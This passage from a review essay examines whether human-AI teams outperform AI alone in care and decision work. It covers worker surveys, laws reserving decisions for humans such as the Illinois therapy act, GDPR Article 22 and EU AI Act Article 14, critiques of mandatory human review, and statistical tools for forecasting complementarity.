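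Workers rated how much they would want AI to do each task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, even though the survey had first prompted workers to think about losing their jobs and whether they enjoyed the task. Only 7% of tasks averaged at least 4, and 6% averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

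Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much collaboration between worker and AI each task would need. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common answer was the middle of the five-point scale, which stands for an equal partnership that achieves complementarity. They call this the level that workers desire, but they asked what a task would *need*, so the answers mix wishes with beliefs about what AI can do. Workers saw this option as "moderate collaboration needed", and people who are unsure often choose the middle of a scale.

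For 47.5% of tasks, workers thought more human involvement was necessary than AI experts did. The experts were judging the AI of early 2025 and would probably think less involvement is necessary now. Both groups associated communication between people with the tasks that most need a human.

The workers worried most often about performance, as Friis and Riley's results would suggest. When describing how they might use AI, 28% expressed fear or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared for their jobs and 16% mentioned its lack of human qualities. Workers in arts, design and media differed from the average, wanting automation for only 17% of their tasks, and workers in care may differ from it too.

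### What people say and what they choose

Respondents in these surveys gave up nothing by answering as they did. HRD's *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust* reports that 80% of Americans would be unwilling to hold a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor, but those respondents were not turning down an actual job.

A simple model shows how an honest answer can differ from a later choice. Let V be the most that a client would pay extra to see a human therapist, p the extra price, t the extra weeks of waiting, and c what she would pay to avoid one week's wait. She chooses the human when

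V > p + c × t.

Suppose V is $60, p is $40 and c is $10. She will choose the human if the extra wait is one week, which brings the total cost to $50, but not if it is three weeks, which brings it to $70. In both cases she would truthfully say in a survey that she prefers a human, since that requires only that V is above zero. So even in a town where 80% of people prefer human therapists, most people might use a chatbot.

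If her objection is absolute, no price or wait will change her mind. A seven-point scale can't distinguish an absolute objection from a strong preference. Researchers could learn more by offering people choices at different prices and waiting times, ideally with real appointments.

People's choices can also be a misleading guide to what they prefer. A man who uses a chatbot because the waiting list is six months long hasn't shown that he likes it better, and a richer man with the same preferences would have paid for a therapist. He could also vote for a law that restricts therapy chatbots without contradicting himself, because he can only choose from what is on offer now and may hope that the law will make the state pay for more therapists.

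Usage data are similarly limited, because low use of AI doesn't show that workers want to keep their tasks. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of conversations with Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. Those workers may not have known what AI could do, or their employers may not have allowed them to use it.

### Four legal rules

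Legislators have reserved decisions for people in quite different ways.

| Rule | What it covers | Can AI decide a case alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | Therapy for the public | No |
| California's SB 1120 | Whether a health insurer covers treatment | Not to refuse or change it on medical grounds |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Only under an exception |
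| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Usually, if people can oversee and stop it |

The strictest is the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on 1 August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing, notes and similar support, but remains fully responsible for it. If the AI support involves recording or transcribing a session, the client must first receive written notice and consent. The professional may not let AI:

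- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

The act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, which is a concern about performance. But the act would ban a chatbot from providing therapy even if it outperformed therapists in every trial, so in effect the act treats therapy the way Friis and Riley's respondents did.

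The act is less clear about some forms of assistance. In the Stockholm trial, a psychologist approved AI-written feedback before patients saw it. The act allows AI to generate recommendations that a professional reviews, but it also limits AI to support that doesn't involve therapeutic communication, which includes written feedback on a patient's behaviour. The act exempts peer support, religious counselling, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A company might therefore try to sell much the same chatbot as a self-help tool, leaving its users with no therapist involved.

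California's rule applies to health insurers, not to the doctors who treat patients. Under *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review and Management* explains that the governor signed the law in September 2024, that it took effect on 1 January 2025, and that it also covers discrimination, disclosure and audits. According to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, insurers may still use AI in their reviews, but a qualified professional must decide whether treatment is medically necessary.

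An analysis for the California Assembly shows that state law already gave these decisions to clinicians, and SB 1120 applies that rule to AI. Its supporters gave both kinds of reason. In statements published by the California Senate, one argument was that algorithms don't fully know a patient's history and can make biased or mistaken decisions, while the president of the California Medical Association said that AI should never replace a physician's expertise and compassion. Compassion is an odd reason for this rule, because an insurer's reviewer may never meet the patient. A better reason to want a clinician who answers for the refusal is that an insurer's financial interest conflicts most with the patient's when it refuses treatment.

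Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

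The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped that change. The Council announced its final negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the European Parliament had yet to agree its own position. The original Article 22 therefore still applied.

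Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 requires a person to check every result only in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

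No company has to comply with it yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, reports that they will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028. Stand-alone systems include AI used in education and employment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before the old deadline.

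### Does mandatory review protect anyone?

Rules like these assume that the human will notice when the AI is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and argues that this assumption is mostly false. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, as Article 22 does. An agency can get around such a rule by having an official approve whatever the software recommends. European regulators have tried to prevent this by insisting that human involvement be meaningful, but Green points out that none of the policies defines "meaningful".

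Even officials who take the job seriously often do it badly. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges made the opposite mistake, and jailed more people because they often overruled recommendations to release defendants. The bail study described earlier fits this criticism, since only a tenth of judges improved on the algorithm by overriding it. Green acknowledges that the child-protection screeners who noticed faulty scores are a partial exception.

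Green's second criticism is that a promise of human review can get a bad system approved. Suppose a benefits tool would wrongly refuse 100 families a year. A council that would otherwise reject the tool adopts it because officials promise that caseworkers will catch 80 of the mistakes. If the caseworkers catch only 10, the tool still wrongly refuses 90 families, and the officials and the software company can blame the caseworkers.

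Much of the evidence compares officials who use an algorithm with the algorithm alone, not with officials who work without one. If the council's old system wrongly refused 150 families, wrongly refusing 90 would be an improvement, though the council should still know that the review contributes little.

Green would require a government agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and democratically approved the justification. Green does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

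One reply is that, besides catching errors, review gives the person affected someone who must hear an appeal and answer for the result. An appeal can also bring in new information. If the software refused a family because of a large payment into their account, the mother can explain that it was a loan from her sister. Most of the evidence that officials override algorithms badly comes from cases where they had no such explanation, so it is weaker evidence against appeals than against routine checking.

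But appeals help only those who make them. If 20 of the 100 wrongly refused families appeal and 15 win, 85 are still wrongly refused. Green warns that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that the harm may happen before they get one. An agency therefore can't use a right of appeal as its main protection against a bad algorithm.

Checking and appeals also need to be set up differently. An official who hears appeals needs time with the family and the power to change the outcome, even if this does little to lower the overall error rate. Routine checking is worthwhile only if it improves decisions, which an agency can test by giving reviewers past cases with known mistakes. The Illinois act requires therapists to review every treatment plan that AI generates for their clients, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether therapists catch the bad plans.

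## Predicting in advance whether a combination will win

A clinic deciding whether therapists should review an AI's treatment plans usually can't tell beforehand whether the review will improve the plans. It can find out only afterwards, and only for the task, version of the AI and group of therapists it tested. Ferrario and colleagues point out that nobody can measure complementarity when a decision is being made, because measuring it requires the right answers, which aren't known yet.

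### What a thousand cases can show

Suppose a hospital records, for each of 1,000 cases, the practitioner's first judgment, the AI's answer, the final decision and, later, the correct answer.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner right | 700 | 80 |
| Practitioner wrong | 130 | 90 |

The AI is right in 83% of cases and the practitioner in 78%. Someone who always chose the better of their two answers would be right in 91%. If the pair always keeps the answers they agree on, their combined accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 91%, depending on how they resolve the 210 disagreements.

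Suppose the final decision follows the practitioner against the AI in 60 of these, and is right in 35. The pair gains 35 correct answers over the AI alone and loses 25, so it reaches 84%. The 95% interval for this gain is roughly

(35 − 25) ± 1.96 × √(35 + 25) = 10 ± 15,

or from −5 to +25 cases. The hospital has seen complementarity in its log, but it can't rule out that the pair is really slightly worse than the AI. The other 940 cases don't help to settle this, because the pair and the AI gave the same answer in all of them.

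The hospital can be much surer that the AI helps its practitioners. In the other 150 disagreements, the final decision follows the AI and is right in 105 cases and wrong in 45. Practitioners with the AI therefore get 60 more cases right than they would alone, with an interval from 36 to 84.

At the same rates, the hospital would need about 4,700 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the one-point gain over the AI, and the supplier may have replaced the AI by then. The calculation also treats every case as independent. If one excellent doctor made most of the 60 successful and unsuccessful overrides, the result is weak evidence about her colleagues.

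Human correction, which Campagner and colleagues showed to be decisive, is 35 out of 60 in this example, but the hospital knows that only because its practitioners have already worked with the AI. Before then, it could use the patterns in the meta-analyses, where human-AI pairs tended to lose when the AI was stronger and the task was to make a decision. Those patterns would have predicted a loss here. A better forecast needs information about the particular task and people, and researchers have developed three main tools for getting it.

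| Tool | What it estimates | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test for extra information | Whether practitioners know anything useful that the AI's data leave out | The AI's data, practitioners' unaided decisions and outcomes |
| Value of information | How much better decisions could be if someone used the AI's predictions perfectly | Unaided decisions, the AI's predictions and outcomes |
| Skill scores | Who works well with AI | The same people's answers with and without AI, on questions of known difficulty |

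A hospital can use the first two before any practitioner has seen the AI's advice. Both need decisions and outcomes for the same cases. Peng and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem implies that any guarantee would also need these data.

### Testing for information the AI lacks

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, start from pairs of patients with identical records. No algorithm that uses only those records can tell the two apart, so a doctor who regularly can must know something else. If doctors know nothing else that matters, swapping their decisions within a pair should make no difference on average. The researchers swap the decisions in about half of the pairs, chosen at random, count the errors, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the swapped versions, the doctors have extra information.

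They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, whom doctors had either admitted to hospital or sent home. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score estimates such a patient's risk from nine facts, including pulse and blood pressure. The doctors were right 55% of the time, judged by who later needed urgent treatment, died or had to return. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with 99% for the doctors.

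The doctors nevertheless knew things that the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, there were 44 in which the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome, compared with about 22 expected by chance. They may, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and aren't among the score's nine inputs.

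The outcome partly depended on the decision, because only admitted patients could count as having had urgent treatment in hospital. This may account for some of the 42 successes. Alur and colleagues partly answer this concern by noting that a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and that they could see which discharged patients came back.

Alur and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary for complementarity, but not as proof of it. Strictly, passing is necessary only for beating the best possible algorithm that uses the same data. A doctor with no extra information could still correct an AI that uses the data badly. A hospital can test for that by matching patients on the AI's prediction instead of on their full records.

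Exact matching is hopeless for X-rays, since no two are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead look for groups of patients that a whole class of models can't tell apart. Within such a group, the covariance between any model's predictions and the outcome is at most some small number α. They prove that a prediction based on the human's judgment then has a lower squared error in that group than any model in the class, by at least

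4 × Cov(outcome, human's judgment)² − 2α.

Suppose no model can distinguish between 100 patients, 50 of whom are ill. A doctor flags 50 of them, and 35 of those are ill. The covariance between the doctor's flags and illness is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, so if α is zero, the squared error falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

A test of this used 500 chest X-rays, eight AI models and three radiologists. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the models at recognising a collapsed lung. But on the 148 X-rays (about 30%) where every model reported a collapse, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients whose lungs had not collapsed.

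Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed all eight models on this group. However, they measured performance by the correlation between answers and truth, which is scored as zero for anyone who gives the same answer every time. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so the models, which diagnosed one in every patient, were right 106 times. The three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. The radiologists clearly saw something the models missed, but a hospital that had them decide these cases would have gained almost no accuracy.

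The method's best test on new cases used the patients with bleeding. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of them into seven groups that simple models couldn't divide further, then made predictions for the remaining 724. Adding the doctors' decisions reduced the squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, but the improvement was not significant. Comparing the errors patient by patient might have been more sensitive than comparing the separate intervals they report. Even so, a test can show almost beyond doubt that doctors have extra information when that information improves predictions only slightly on average.

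Doctors' judgment may be more useful if the hospital uses it selectively. Under one policy, doctors decided only for the group where their judgment added most, and fixed rules decided the other 86% of cases. Needless admissions fell from 77% to 54% of the patients who could have gone home. But the policy caught 97.4% of serious cases, and guidelines require at least 99%. Alur and colleagues also chose it from 2,187 possible policies based on its results for the same 724 patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on others.

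### Estimating what the AI could add

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimate how much room for improvement there is. (The claimed limit on error correlation discussed earlier comes from a different paper, by Guo, Wu and Yiu.) Their measure is

R(human's decisions and AI's predictions) − R(human's decisions),

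where R is the best average result that anyone could achieve with that information. It resembles the marginal value in Amin and colleagues' theory, but replaces what the human knows, which nobody can observe, with what the human decided, which a hospital can record. Swapping the two roles gives the value that the human could add to the AI.

A practitioner can know things that a record of their decisions doesn't show. In the 1,000-case log, the AI is right in 130 disagreements and the practitioner in 80. If that ratio is the same for "yes" and "no" answers, the best rule based only on the two answers is to always follow the AI, so the practitioner's estimated value would be zero. Yet the practitioner added ten correct decisions by knowing when to overrule the AI. Recording practitioners' confidence would make this knowledge easier to detect.

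Guo and colleagues tested in a preregistered experiment whether their measure could predict which of two AIs would help people more. The 421 participants estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, from six facts about each house. The researchers labelled two of these facts, including the year of remodelling, only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could barely use them. One AI used all six facts and the other used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

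By their measure, the AI with all six facts could add about 75% more to people's decisions than the other AI. It reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, while the other AI reduced them by 5.96. The first reduction was larger, as predicted, but the difference is tiny and the intervals overlap.

It also seems to come from one version of the experiment, in which participants saw highlights showing where the AI was using information that people tend to lack. With the highlights, the AI with six facts reduced errors by 6.94 points and the other by 5.31. If the groups were similar in size, the averages imply that without the highlights the AI with less to offer helped slightly more, by about 6.3 points against 5.9. So the measure predicted which AI could help people more, but that AI did so only with the highlights. The experiment compared people with AI to people alone, so it didn't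 test whether people with AI beat the AI alone.

People can gain much less from an AI's predictions than the information in them would allow. In an analysis of deepfake detection, Guo and colleagues estimated that an AI's predictions contained about 65% of all the useful information available about whether videos were genuine, while people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%. A high value of information is therefore a reason to try a combination, but it is a poor predictor of how well people will use that information.

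*ComplLLM* (2026) reports extending the method to written text by training a language model to find signals that decision-makers have overlooked. This could matter in social work, where much of what people know about a family is in case notes.

### Scoring people's skill with AI

How well advice works also depends on who receives it. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, had 667 people solve reasoning problems with and without AI, and estimated two skills for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form,

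chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty)).

Suppose two nurses both have a skill of 0 when working alone, so each gets a question of difficulty 0 right half the time. With AI, one nurse's skill rises to 1 and the other's to 2, and their chances of getting the same question right rise to 73% and 88%. A manager who had tested them only without AI could not have predicted the difference.

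In Riedl and Weidmann's study, participants improved by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 23 with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. People who were good at working out what others know and think did better than other participants when using AI, but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that these people are better at judging what the AI knows and adapt what they tell it.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that a statistical model with two separate skills had better expected accuracy on new answers than a model with one, by about five standard errors. People who gained most from AI on questions it could solve also tended to gain most on questions it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80. If people had simply copied the AI, skill in using it should have helped mainly with the questions it could solve. The paper also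 reports that people with no ability to take another's perspective would gain nothing from AI, but the interval around that estimate includes a considerable benefit.

These results are good evidence that working with AI is a separate skill worth measuring. They don't show that scores on reasoning puzzles with GPT-4o predict how well people will use a different system to assess children at risk. An employer could use such scores to decide whom to train or assign to an AI-assisted task, but the reported gains are measured only against people working alone.

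### A design framework and joint benchmarks

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, take a broader approach, treating a human and an AI as a team that has to reason, remember and direct its attention. They consider how trust, training, shared understanding and task structure affect the team. They advise designers to define goals and constraints, divide up roles, organise who attends to and questions what, build shared stores of knowledge, and keep training and evaluating the team.

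Much of this fits the evidence, especially the advice to divide roles. But Ferrario and colleagues object that the framework is high-level, and neither formal nor prescriptive. Two hospitals could follow all of its advice and only one end up with a human-AI pair that outperforms the AI alone, and the framework gives no way to predict which. It is more useful as a list of things to check when a combination performs worse than expected.

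*UpBench* (2025) describes Haupt and Brynjolfsson's proposal for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve benchmark tasks together. Suppose one AI is right 85% of the time alone and 86% with nurses, while another is right 80% of the time alone and 89% with nurses. The first would score higher on an ordinary benchmark, but the second would score higher on a joint one. Developers compete on benchmark scores, so joint tests could also lead them to build better assistants.

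Such a benchmark should still report how accurate each AI is alone. If a third AI were right 92% of the time alone and 90% with nurses, it would have the highest joint score but would also be the only one of the three that was less accurate with nurses than alone.

Joint tests take a lot of time, because people have to repeat them for every new model. At the rates in the 1,000-case log, detecting a one-point gain would take about 4,700 assisted decisions, or nearly 400 hours of practitioners' time at five minutes each. The results would also depend on who took part. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), which builds on the proposal, argues that researchers can overcome such difficulties. That seems right for a few important professions, but a joint score from one group of nurses would be only a starting point for a hospital with different nurses and patients.

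### Past success as evidence

Ferrario and colleagues explain what a good record justifies using reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. They treat a person using an AI in a fixed way for a given task as a process that produces beliefs. On their account, a patient has good reason to accept the resulting diagnosis if the process is reliable, and past complementarity is evidence that it is.

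Other kinds of evidence can outweigh this one. The patient should also care whether the process predicts the right thing, whether someone has tested it on similar patients, whether staff receive training, and whether anyone monitors errors and rechecks the system after an update. A process can also be reliable without complementarity. For these reasons, Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require complementarity by law.

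They also propose to count a gain only if it is worth its cost:

reduction in error − λ × cost > 0,

where λ is how large a reduction in error the organisation demands for each unit of cost. In the 1,000-case log, suppose reviewing the AI's answer takes four minutes per case. The hospital spends about 67 hours for ten extra correct decisions, or nearly seven hours for each. That is cheap if the errors are missed cancers and expensive if they are wrongly coded invoices.

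On this account, it is hard to say when a process is still the same one. Ferrario and colleagues define a process by its task, its way of working and its AI, so strictly an updated AI makes a new process with no record. In practice, they say that updates and changes in the patients weaken the evidence. How much is an empirical question, and it matters a great deal when suppliers replace their models every few months.

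### How a correct prediction expires

Chess is the best-known case of a human-AI combination that stopped winning. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts that the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "centaur chess", in which a person plays with a computer's help, after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. For some years, human-computer teams could beat engines playing alone, so a prediction that they would win was correct at the time. Kasparov noted that the human's role changed as the programs grew stronger. Eventually the engines became so strong that a person who overruled one usually chose a worse move.

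This can happen even if the practitioners get no worse. Suppose that, in the 1,000-case log, a new version of the AI corrects 100 of its 170 errors and makes no new ones. The practitioner was right in 50 of those 100 cases and wrong in the other 50. The AI is now right in 930 cases. The cases in which only the practitioner is right have fallen to 30, and those in which only the AI is right have risen to 180.

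With the old version, practitioners kept their own answer in 44% of the disagreements where they were right and 19% of those where they were wrong. If these rates hold with the new version, practitioners will correct about 13 of the AI's errors and override about 35 of its correct answers.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner alone | 78% | 78% |
| AI alone | 83% | 93% |
| Together | 84% | 91% |

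The pair has improved by seven points but is now less accurate than the AI alone. A hospital that tracked only the accuracy of its final decisions would see a large improvement and have no reason to suspect that it would now get more decisions right if the AI decided alone.

A prediction that a combination will fail can also become outdated, because practitioners may adapt, as the radiologists described earlier did when they came to overrule an AI less often. People may also get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Berger and colleagues tentatively found that human-AI pairs do better with feedback, which suggests that a single early trial could understate what they can achieve.

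A prediction that a combination will win can also last longer in care work than in chess. Chess players and engines both see the whole board, so a human partner could contribute only by understanding the position better, and a stronger engine removes that advantage. The emergency doctors had facts that were not in the score's data, so a better model trained on the same nine facts would still lack them. The doctors' advantage would shrink only if the hospital gave the AI more data.

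A hospital can therefore decide when to test again based on what its practitioners contribute. If they read the same scans better than the AI does, every new version of the AI is a reason to repeat the test. If their contribution is knowing things the AI has no access to, changes in the AI's data are a stronger reason to retest than new versions are.

In either case, the hospital can make a first forecast with little effort before any practitioner uses a new version. It can run the new version on the 1,000 logged cases, count the disagreements again, and apply the practitioners' old rates of overruling, as in the example. The forecast will be wrong if practitioners treat the new version differently, so the hospital should then compare the forecast with their first few hundred real decisions.
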